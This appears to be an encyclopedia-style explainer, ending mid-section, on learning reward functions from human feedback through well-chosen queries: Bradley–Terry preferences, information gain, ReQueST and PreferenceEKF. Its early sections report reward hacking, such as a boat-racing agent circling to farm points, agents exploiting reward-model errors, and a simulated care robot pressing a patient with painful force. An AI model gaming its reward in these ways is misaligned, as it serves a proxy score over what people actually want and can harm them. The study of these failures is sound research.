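# Active learning of reward functions: choosing informative questions without leaving familiar ground

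## How a reward function is learned by asking a person

Active learning of reward functions is a family of machine-learning methods for finding out what a person wants from an automated agent by asking that person a small number of well-chosen questions. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that grades the result, and shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The rules of a board game supply this number, but no such rules exist for driving a car or tidying a kitchen. Researchers therefore train a second program, the reward model, to predict how good a person would judge a piece of behaviour to be, and the agent works for the predicted reward. The wider approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) credit it with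 a decisive role in directing large language models towards human aims.

### An agent, a goal and a trap

Much of what follows uses a small example from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019). A square map runs from (0, 0) at the lower left to (1, 1) at the upper right, with a circular goal towards the lower left and a circular trap towards the upper right. The agent is a dot that must reach the goal and avoid the trap, and it starts with no information about where either is.

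The dot's position is the state, written s. Its action a is a velocity, which moves it by less than 0.01 per step. A trajectory τ, or path, is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The reward on this map is +1 for a step that ends inside the goal, −10 for a step that ends inside the trap and 0 anywhere else. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards along the trajectory (often with later rewards counting for slightly less). A path that spends five steps in the goal has a return of 5, which drops to −5 if one step on the way ends inside the trap.

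### Why people struggle to write rewards by hand

Anyone who knew where the two circles are could write down the reward for this map, but most tasks are harder. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% of them had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a toy task on a small grid, where a creature has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from the one they intended. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts grading each step on its own merits, while the learning algorithm adds the grades up. Suppose a designer of the map gives half a point for every step spent near the goal and ten points for entering it, which ends the run. Each number looks sensible on its own,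 but an agent that hovers outside the goal for more than twenty steps earns more than one that goes in.

The hovering agent is an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that the reward function or reward model scores highly but the person would not. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and did not finish the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

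*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking in terms of a proxy, which is the reward in use, and a true reward, which is the person's real standard. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that π′ has the higher expected return under the proxy and the lower one under the true reward. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0 points), although the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may also act at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is not hackable only if it ranks all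 policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

That test is very strict, because a proxy fails it if there is one bad pair of policies, even if training would never come near either of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a narrower definition, which requires that the proxy was reasonable to begin with and that the true reward ends up below a set threshold.

Having language models write reward functions has not removed the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model drafts a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises the draft. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted policies that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place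 earned about as much. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The study is small, with only two raters, but people would probably agree that pressing that hard is unacceptable.

### Once round the loop

The alternative is to have people judge behaviour they are shown. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much of the later work by running three processes side by side. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy towards higher reward, as predicted by a reward model. The system selects pieces of the agent's behaviour and asks a person to judge them. As answers come back, the system refits the reward model to all the answers so far,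 and the agent continues with the new version.

On the map, the loop starts from a few labelled demonstrations that wander from (0, 0) to the goal. They contain mostly neutral positions at the lower left and some good ones a little farther up and to the right. A reward model fitted to so little extrapolates the trend, and Reddy and colleagues found that the positions with the highest predicted reward lay at first in the upper right corner, well past the goal. An agent trained at this stage would be open to reward hacking. So the system makes those positions its next queries, the answer comes back "neutral", and the refit removes the false promise. After a few more rounds the highest predictions gather inside the goal. (The "person" here was a short program that checked each position against the true map, a convenience that many experiments in this field share.)

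Several rounds of labelling are normal with real people too. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained robot arms to lift and stack objects. Their early policies often exploited "delusions", their term for high predicted rewards for undesired behaviour. An annotator labelled some of the episodes where this happened, and the team retrained. Two or three such cycles per task were usually enough.

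### Forms of answer

In the map example, the person labels a position as good, neutral or unsafe, so the reward model is a classifier. Its predicted reward is the average of the three category rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If the classifier rates a position 60% good, 30% neutral and 10% unsafe, the predicted reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.4, which is negative because of the 10% chance of the trap.

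Christiano and colleagues asked for pairwise preferences instead. The person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and says which is better, with the option of calling them equal or impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To get from comparisons back to a reward, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that links the chance of preferring one item to the difference between two hidden scores:

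P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

Here R(τ) is the total reward along clip τ. If the two clips have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one clip ends with a single step in the goal and the other stays on neutral ground, the gap is 1 and the person prefers the better clip with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

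The algorithm fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, in practice by minimising −log P for the answers the person gave. With a predicted gap of 1, this penalty is 0.31 if the person agrees with the prediction and 1.31 if not, so surprising answers change the model more. The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this too optimistic and assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

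A reward sketch gives far more information than a single choice between two clips. The person draws a curve under a video to show how well things are going at each moment. Cabi and colleagues, who introduced the method, report that one annotator can grade hundreds of frames a minute. Their annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better but poorly on the overall scale, so the team trained the reward model on the order of the frames and on a success threshold rather than on the drawn values. They note that sketching would be hard for tasks like walking, where the motion repeats and no moment is closer to the end than another. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses sketches for an agent that collects apples near a cliff edge, and the curve falls below zero as the agent nears the drop.

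People can also answer with corrections, emergency stops or comments in plain language. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits six types of feedback into one scheme that treats every answer as a choice from a set of options. The example here needs only categories, preferences and sketches.

### Scarce labels

Every answer takes a person's time, whatever its form. Agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues say that having a person reward all of it would be prohibitively expensive. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The simulated robots needed about 700 comparisons and the Atari video games 5,500, so people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Even so, Christiano and colleagues estimate that the labour for a typical game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25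 for the computing.

If a person can judge only a small part of the behaviour, the choice of which part matters. Active learning selects the examples to label so that fewer labels are needed to reach the same accuracy. It usually relies on an acquisition function, which scores how useful each candidate query would be. However, Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks their selection rule led to worse performance than picking queries at random.

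A deeper difficulty is that the most informative queries tend to lie where data are thin. On the map, one label inside the trap would improve the reward model far more than a hundredth label beside the starting point, which the model can already predict, because the data contain no paths through the trap. An agent that learns by ordinary trial and error can fill that gap only by entering the trap, which Rahtz and colleagues compare to driving a car off a cliff in order to learn not to. ReQueST, a method from Reddy and colleagues, avoids the visit by composing queries inside a learned model of the environment, with a likelihood penalty on improbable trajectories. It can then ask the person about the trap, but every part of the system has little evidence to work from: the learned environment may show impossible motion, the estimate of remaining uncertainty rests on the same thin data, and the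 person may not know how to interpret the clip.

### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

Researchers often call such a query "off-distribution", which can refer to any of three distributions. The training distribution is the range and frequency of behaviour in the data a model learned from. For the reward model on the map, that data is the labelled paths around (0, 0); a learned simulator has its own training data, which may cover a wider or narrower range. The policy distribution is the behaviour of the agent currently being trained, and it changes whenever the agent improves. The deployment distribution is what the finished agent encounters in use. Reddy and colleagues made it differ on purpose by having the agent practise from (0, 0) but starting it at (1, 1) for the final test, with the trap between it and the goal.

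A place can be familiar in one sense but not in another. The demonstrator took a winding route to the goal and the trained agent went straight there, so the outer bends of that route are in the training distribution but no longer in the policy distribution. The rim of the trap is in neither, but an agent that starts at (1, 1) has to find its way around it. The corner at (0, 1) is not on any sensible route from either start, so a label there would give the reward model new information but be of little use to the agent.

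The policy can also move on to behaviour that the training data doesn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The early labels had captured only part of the true reward, and nobody had judged the agent's later behaviour. Conversely, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that query-selection rules often pick behaviour that the current policy no longer produces.

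Deployment is the hardest of the three to plan for, because the data may contain no sign of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about handwritten rewards. Designers check a reward against the training scenarios they have in mind, but the agent later meets new terrain where that reward misleads it. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) explains that agents on the map that practise from the lower left find the goal at once and stop exploring, so no query shows the trap. Reward models trained on those agents' real paths did at least as well as ReQueST's when tested from (0, 0), but never brought an agent to the goal from (1, 1).

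## How the value of a query is scored

An acquisition function has to rate a question before the person answers it. In principle, the right measure is how much better the agent would do with the answer than without it, which decision theorists call the value of information. Nobody can calculate this for most problems, so researchers use scores that are easier to compute.

### What an answer is worth

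Suppose the agent on the map has two routes to the goal. The detour is safe and leaves time for three steps inside the goal, so its return is 3. The shortcut has a return of 5 if the ground is clear and −5 if one step ends in the trap. The reward model gives a 70% chance that the ground is clear. The shortcut's expected return is therefore 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2, and the agent takes the detour.

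Now let the agent ask about the shortcut first. With probability 70% the person says it is clear, and the agent earns 5. Otherwise the agent takes the detour and earns 3. The expected return is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4, so the question is worth 4.4 − 3 = 1.4. The general formula is:

VOI(Q) = Σ P(q) × V(after answer q) − V(now)

The sum runs over the possible answers q to the query Q, and P(q) is the agent's current probability for each answer. V is the expected return of the best policy given the agent's beliefs. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses the same definition for recommender systems, where V is the expected value of the best recommendation, and suggests that the score can also be used to decide when to stop asking.

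A question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that pay a fee each time they observe a reward, and points out that they should not pay to learn the rewards of states they cannot avoid. If every route passes through the same state, knowing its reward does not help the agent choose between them. The paper estimates the value of knowing one reward by comparing the returns of an agent that knows it with those of an agent that does not.

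This calculation takes a minute with two routes, but Reddy and colleagues consider it intractable for realistic problems with continuous states, because it requires finding the best policy for each updated reward model and averaging over all the trajectories that might follow. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair they showed to a person, so their 5,500 questions came from about 55,000 candidates. To score each candidate by brute force, they would have had to train an agent for each of two possible answers. At about a day per training run, that comes to roughly 300 years of computing.

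The formula also requires knowing where the agent will end up working, so more computing would not solve the whole problem. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) notes that in active learning generally, it may not be clear in advance what the learner will face in use or how its mistakes will count.

The formula also accounts for only one question at a time. Suppose the shortcut crosses two doubtful patches, each with a 50% chance of being a trap. If the person says the first is clear, the shortcut's expected return is still only 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0, so the agent keeps to the detour. Either question alone is therefore worth nothing, but asking both reveals a clear shortcut a quarter of the time, which is worth 0.25 × (5 − 3) = 0.5. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns that one-step scoring will miss such pairs.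 However, planning whole sequences of questions is much harder, and most methods are greedy, meaning they pick the best single question each time.

One-step value of information is still practical when the decision is small. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) derives it for asking a person which of two actions is better in the agent's current state. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses it, minus a penalty for asking, to decide whether an assistant should ask its user a question or act.

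### Cheaper scores

The usual substitute scores leave out the agent and measure how much an answer would reveal about the reward function. They compare what several reward models, all of which fit the answers so far, predict the person will say.

Suppose two reward models are equally credible, and there are two possible queries, each a pair of clips. On query A, both models give a 50% chance that the person will prefer the first clip. On query B, one model gives 90% and the other 10%. Query B is the better question because its answer will be strong evidence for one model over the other. The answer to query A cannot favour either model, since both gave it the same probability.

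**Predictive entropy** measures how unsure the models are, taken together, about the answer. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy score of a query is H(p̄), where p̄ is the average of the models' predicted probabilities for one of the two possible answers. H is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0 when the answer is certain. A query on which the models conflict and a query on which they agree that the person's answer is a coin toss can both have an average of 50%, in which case both get the maximum score of 1 bit. Houlsby and colleagues note that algorithms guided by entropy alone can repeatedly ask about cases where the answers are noisy.

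**Volume removal** comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Each possible reward function carries some weight. When an answer arrives, the algorithm multiplies each function's weight by the probability that the function gave to that answer, so functions that predicted it badly lose the most. The best query is the one that should remove the most weight in total. For a choice between two clips, the expected amount is:

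Volume removed = 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

In tests on simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not compose new ones. They also proved a limit on how many rounds it needs. But the volume removal formula contains only the average prediction, so, like entropy, it cannot tell A from B, and it gives both its top score of 0.5. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query showing the same clip twice always gets the top score, even though the answer carries no information. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query usually stops early, at one that is only better than its neighbours.

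**Ensemble disagreement** measures the spread of the predictions, most simply as their variance. The variance is 0 for query A and 0.16 for query B, so it correctly ranks B higher. But variance treats all gaps of the same size alike. Predictions of 60% and 40% have the same variance as predictions of 99% and 79%, even though an answer in the second case gives about three times as much information about which model is right (0.09 bits against 0.03).

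**Information gain**, the source of those last two figures, subtracts the part of the uncertainty that no amount of learning about the reward could remove:

Information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the prediction of model i. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the right reward model were known, because people do not always answer consistently. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for query A and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for query B.

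| Score | Query A (50%, 50%) | Query B (90%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of predictions | 0 | 0.16 |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The same number can be calculated as a drop in uncertainty about the models, which makes the name clearer. Before query B, the two models are equally credible, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After either answer, Bayes' rule puts the odds at 90 to 10, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the answer has removed 0.53 bits. The two calculations always agree, and Houlsby and colleagues use this fact in their method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). Calculating the drop directly requires a fresh update for every candidate query and every possible answer, and then measuring uncertainty over all the parameters of the reward function. The earlier calculation needs only the models'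 predictions.

Disagreement and information gain can be the same quantity. For one of their four acquisition functions, Reddy and colleagues measure disagreement as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between each model's prediction and the ensemble's average. For a single label, this is algebraically identical to information gain, although they list information gain as an alternative they did not test.

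Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, using 100 randomly generated reward functions. Information gain led to faster learning on all four. They then asked 15 people to answer 15 questions from each method on the driving and tossing tasks, and to compare the resulting behaviour. The participants significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. This may be partly because the second term of the formula lowers the score of questions people find hard to answer.

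The same paper gives a rule for when to stop. If each question has a cost c(Q), the system should ask the one with the highest information gain minus cost, and stop once that difference is negative for every question. Bıyık and colleagues present this rule as optimal, and greedy selection as close to optimal, because on average each answer leaves less for later ones to reveal. Their argument seems weaker than they thought, since a surprising answer can lead to new questions that are worth more than the old ones. According to a 2024 paper that Bıyık co-wrote, greedy information gain has no known guarantee. The proof of the stopping rule also relies on later answers revealing less on average.

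### Differences that change no behaviour

Information gain counts anything an answer reveals about the reward function, even if it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose the two reward models differ only about the corner at (0, 1), which no sensible route visits. A question about the corner still scores 0.53 bits, although the answer will not change the agent's path. Information gain also counts learning the scale of the rewards, although doubling them all would not change how a return-maximising agent behaves.

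*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) argues that information gain wastes questions because it treats every parameter as equally important, including those that affect only a handful of trajectories. Information gain also doesn't account for where the reward function will be used.

Earlier methods had tried to tie the value of a query more closely to behaviour. A 2020 method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith finds the two plausible reward functions for which mistaking one for the other would lose the most return, then shows the person the best trajectory for each. According to Ellis and colleagues, this finds the best trajectory in fewer questions than information gain does, but the algorithm must be able to compute the best trajectory for any reward function it considers. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*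 (2021) narrows the search to policies that might be optimal and chooses queries that are informative about the differences between their returns. This method also needs a reinforcement-learning algorithm to produce those policies.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer say what counts as a difference. The designer supplies an alignment measure f(R, R′), which is high when two reward functions agree on whatever matters for the task. The score of a query is the agreement to expect after the answer:

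Score(Q) = Σ P(q) × E[f(R, R′) after answer q]

Here R and R′ are two reward functions drawn at random from those still plausible, and E is the average over such draws. R′ stands in for the true reward, which is unknown. If all the plausible functions agree on what matters, more questions are pointless, even if their parameters are still far apart.

For the two reward models from before, let f be 0 if both functions send the agent along the same path and −1 if they do not. Suppose first that the models favour different paths. At the start, the models are equally likely, so two random draws differ half the time and the expected agreement is −0.5. Query A leaves the score at −0.5. Query B shifts the odds to 90 to 10, so two draws differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and the score rises to −0.18. If the models instead differ only about the corner, f is 0 for every pair, so both queries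 score 0 and there is no reason to ask either.

Computing the score directly would require new draws of reward functions for every query and every answer. Ellis and colleagues show that one set of draws is enough if the algorithm weights each pair of functions by how well both predicted the answer. They also show that ordinary information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of a reward function's probability after the answer.

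Three alignment measures were tried. The first measures whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and the second whether they rank a set of trajectories the same way. The third is EPIC, an existing distance between reward functions that ignores changes that don't affect the best policy. For the first two, the designer can take the comparisons or trajectories from the setting where the agent will work.

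All three experiments learned a reward in one setting and used it in another:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the reward then had to suit a different make of arm.
- A reward for writing quality, learned from comments in a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, had to carry over to a forum about philosophy.

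The new scores beat information gain in every case, by up to 85%. In the Reddit task, the measure based on predicted answers did better than the ranking measure even when judged by ranking.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from skipping irrelevant parameters, which is the main argument for the new scores. In every experiment, the new scores used knowledge of the second setting and information gain did not, so that knowledge could account for some or all of the advantage. A test with one setting throughout would help separate the two effects. The answers were also simulated. Even in the Reddit task, the "true" standard of good writing was a random weighting of features such as reading ease and sentiment.

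### Keeping track of uncertainty in a neural network

To use any of these scores, a system needs a set of plausible reward functions. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, standard sampling methods can draw sets of weights that fit the answers. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) allows more flexible rewards by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Sampling weights becomes very slow for a neural network, which has thousands of them or many more. Ellis and colleagues leave the extension of their score to deep networks for future work.

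The common workaround is to train several networks and treat them as the sample. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on a random resample of the labels, and sent the person the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most. They called this "a crude approximation" and said they would ideally have used the expected value of information. In a comparison that used simulated answers, random queries did better than this method on some tasks.

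A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the ensemble. They reported that it had not improved on random selection and had slowed updates to the reward model, so they chose clips at random for all nine games. Neither paper explains why selecting clips by disagreement helped so little. Three networks may be too few to estimate uncertainty well. The candidate clips also all came from the agent's own play, so they may have been about equally informative.

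Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, try to improve the estimate by replacing the ensemble with a single network and a running record of how uncertain its weights are. Their method, PreferenceEKF, is based on the extended Kalman filter, a technique from navigation and robotics for estimating a hidden quantity from a series of noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the network's weights, and each of the person's answers is a measurement.

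The filter stores a best estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix, a table that records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights go together. For each query, the network first predicts the probability ŷ that the person will prefer the first clip, using the Bradley–Terry formula. When the answer y arrives (1 for the first clip, 0 for the second), the filter corrects the estimate:

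New estimate = old estimate + K × (y − ŷ)

The Kalman gain, K, sets how much the answer changes the estimate of the weights. It is large when the weights are uncertain and the prediction was close to 50%, and it approaches zero when the network was already confident. The filter then reduces the uncertainty recorded in the covariance matrix. It does not need to reprocess earlier answers, because the estimate and the matrix already reflect them.

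For a whole network, the matrix would be too big. A small network with 5,000 weights would need one with 25 million entries. PreferenceEKF therefore lets the weights vary only along a limited number of directions, usually 200, which cuts the matrix to 40,000 entries:

θ = Az + θ*

Here θ is the full set of weights, θ* is a fixed starting point, z is a list of 200 numbers and A is a fixed matrix that translates z into changes to the weights. The filter works only on z. To build A, Zhou and Biyik train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, save its weights at regular intervals and extract the main directions in which the weights moved. Randomly chosen directions work about as well if there are enough of them. The system can then draw 100 versions of z, turn each into a reward model and calculate information gain from the models' predictions.

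Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks and three other methods on 12 control tasks, such as simulated walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Each run had 60 questions with simulated answers, roughly 5% to 15% of which were wrong. PreferenceEKF learned to predict new preferences faster than the ensemble, even when it was limited to five sampled models. It also ran about five times as fast. The speed comparison favours PreferenceEKF because the ensemble retrained on all the answers after every question. But when the ensemble was limited to the same amount of computing per update as PreferenceEKF, it failed to learn the preferences.

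The results on calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, were more mixed. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, but the ensemble had a slightly better Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both results come from a single task with three runs.

The evidence that PreferenceEKF chooses better questions is much weaker. Zhou and Biyik ran each method with selected queries and again with random ones, and measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a method learns faster:

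| Comparison | Average difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF, selected against random queries | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble, selected against random queries | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF against ensemble, both with selected queries | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

Selecting queries helped the ensemble a good deal but made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF. Going by these averages, PreferenceEKF with random queries would still beat the ensemble with selected ones by about 0.04, so most of its advantage seems to come from making better use of each answer. The choice of score mattered somewhat. Zhou and Biyik tried three, and information gain was the only one with which every method did at least about as well as with random queries. With disagreement or entropy, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random queries.

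The evidence for selection was even weaker with real people's answers. On a set of crowd-sourced preferences, selection did not beat random choice for any of the five methods, and none of the methods predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels mixed many people's tastes, whereas their filter assumes a single set of preferences.

They also trained agents on the finished reward models. The agents performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model, and they matched or did slightly worse than agents trained on the true reward. Better predictions of people's preferences had not led to better behaviour, and improvement in behaviour is what the value of information is supposed to measure.

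## Composing queries under a likelihood penalty

An acquisition function only ranks the candidates it is given, and the best question may not be among them. Clips of the agent's own play, for instance, never show the trap on the map. ReQueST instead composes its queries, using an optimiser that gradually adjusts an imagined trajectory to raise its acquisition score. Reddy and colleagues warn that an unrestrained search can produce trajectories that make no sense to the person and are unlikely to come up in use, so they penalise improbable ones.

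### The ReQueST loop

ReQueST first learns how the environment behaves, without using labels, by fitting a generative model to recordings of agents acting in the training environment. One part of this model gives the probability of starting in each state, and the other, the dynamics model, gives the probability of each next state after a given action. Reddy and colleagues had the agents act at random, which would be dangerous with a real car, and they suggest that safe demonstrations could replace the random data. They also note that one generative model can serve many later tasks, so data collection, with its risk of accidents, need not be repeated for each one.

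Rahtz and colleagues recorded twenty contractors moving around the apple-collecting world for a total of 160 hours. They told the contractors to explore and not just collect apples, so that the dynamics model would cover as many situations as possible. Keyboards allow only a few fixed movements, so the team varied the size of each movement at random. Otherwise the model would have had no data on the in-between actions that the optimiser might try later.

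In a driving game, each state is an image with thousands of pixel values. Adjusting them one by one would be slow, and many of the results would not look like a road. Reddy and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the image from it. The autoencoder reduces each driving image from 12,288 values to 32, and the optimiser works on those 32 numbers.

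After that, ReQueST works in rounds:

1. For each of four acquisition functions J, the optimiser searches for the trajectory τ with the highest value of J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where p(τ) is the probability that the generative model gives to the trajectory.
2. The person labels every step of the four trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. The system adds the labels to its data and refits an ensemble of four reward models. All four train on the same labels and differ only in their random starting weights.
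4. The rounds continue until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

Each query on the map is a single move, so one round yields four labels. Each driving query lasts 50 steps, so a round yields 200 labels.

The queries help the person decide when to stop, because they show what the reward model currently predicts to be best and worst. Reddy and colleagues also suggest checking whether the queries on which the models disagree look ambiguous to the person. If those queries are still easy to judge, the reward model needs more training. After the last round, the agent uses the dynamics model to find the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, takes the first action and plans again.

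### The four acquisition functions

| Function | What it measures | What it should expose | Queries on the map after a few rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| J_u (uncertainty) | Ensemble disagreement, averaged over the steps | Cases where a label would change the predictions | Around the edges of the goal and the trap |
| J₊ (high reward) | Total predicted reward | Behaviour that the reward model overrates | Inside the goal |
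| J₋ (low reward) | Total predicted reward with the sign reversed | Dangerous behaviour missing from the data | Inside the trap |
| J_n (novelty) | Distance from the trajectories already labelled | Regions that nobody has labelled | In the corners |

J_u, the disagreement score from the previous section, is zero wherever all four networks make the same mistake, so it misses those mistakes. J₊ can catch them if the networks agree on a reward that is too high. Such overestimates are the errors most likely to lead to reward hacking.

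J₋ is harder to justify by the value of information, and Reddy and colleagues do not try to. They include it because unsafe states are rare in ordinary data, and a classifier learns a category poorly from very few examples. Labels on low-reward queries can also reveal when the reward model classifies a safe state as unsafe, such as a harmless stretch of road.

J_n ignores the predictions. It is meant for the early rounds, when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are still poor and the reward model can't yet usefully distinguish good from bad. Each pair of states contributes −exp(−distance), so moving further from the labelled data has less effect as the distance grows. Increasing the distance from 0 to 1 raises the contribution by 0.63, while increasing it from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.03.

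Reddy and colleagues compose a separate trajectory for each function, but note that the functions could be added together. For example, the sum of J₊ and J_n would favour trajectories that are both highly rated and unfamiliar. In the driving game, the four functions produced visibly different clips. In the high-reward clip, the car drove down the road and took a bend. In the low-reward clip, it left the road as fast as it could. In the uncertainty clip, it went to the edge of the road and slowed down. In the novelty clip, it stood still, because nearly all the training data showed a moving car.

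### What the penalty punishes

The low-reward car raises an obvious question. Driving straight off the road is unusual behaviour, so one might expect a penalty on improbable trajectories to prevent it. It doesn't, because of what p(τ) contains:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

The first factor is the probability of the start state. Each of the others is the probability of the next state given the current state and action. No factor gives the probability that anyone would choose the action, which amounts to treating all actions as equally likely. The penalty is therefore small if the car leaves the road because the driver turns the wheel hard, as the dynamics model predicts, but large if it leaves the road while the wheel is straight.

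On the map, suppose the dynamics model expects the dot to land close to its predicted position, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction. A jump that lands 0.1 away from the prediction lowers log p by ½ × (0.1 / 0.01)² = 50. A path that walks into the trap at normal speed loses nothing, because every step lands where the model predicts. (In the actual map experiment, Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0, so the dot could jump from the start to any position in a single move.)

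Safe questions about unsafe behaviour are possible because p(τ) leaves out the action probabilities. If it included those of a careful driver who swerves towards the verge once in a thousand steps, each swerve would lower log p by about 7, and ten would lower it by about 69. The penalty would then work directly against J₋. The drawback of leaving them out is that a trajectory can have a high p(τ) even if no sensible agent would follow it, since "likely" here means only that the environment could respond in this way.

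The start-state factor can do more harm. On the map, no training run starts at (1, 1), so a trajectory that begins there has probability zero, and any positive λ rules it out. Penalising unfamiliar starts would therefore exclude the situation in which the finished agent has to work. In the driving and apple-collecting experiments, every query started from a recorded scene, which kept the opening image realistic but limited the questions to situations that had already come up.

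*CRED* (2026) searches over environments as well as trajectories. For each environment it considers, it samples reward functions from its current beliefs, generates candidate trajectories and looks for the pair whose comparison offers the highest information gain. If an environment never brings two goals into conflict, the person has little to choose between, so changing the environment can be more informative than changing the motion.

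If the spread of the dynamics model's predictions varies from place to place, the penalty also falls on places where the next state is hard to predict. Suppose the predictions spread out five times as widely on gravel as on tarmac. Even the most likely next position on gravel then has a lower probability density, by a factor of 5 in each direction. On a two-dimensional map, that lowers log p by 3.2 per step, or 161 over 50 steps. This alone will make the optimiser avoid gravel, even though the trajectories there are possible. All of this assumes that the estimate of log p is accurate, but it can be wrong in unfamiliar places.

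### The most probable query is not a typical one

The objective has a simple interpretation. Dividing J(τ) + λ log p(τ) by λ does not change which trajectory comes out on top, so for any positive λ the optimiser is looking for the highest point of:

p(τ) × exp(J(τ) / λ)

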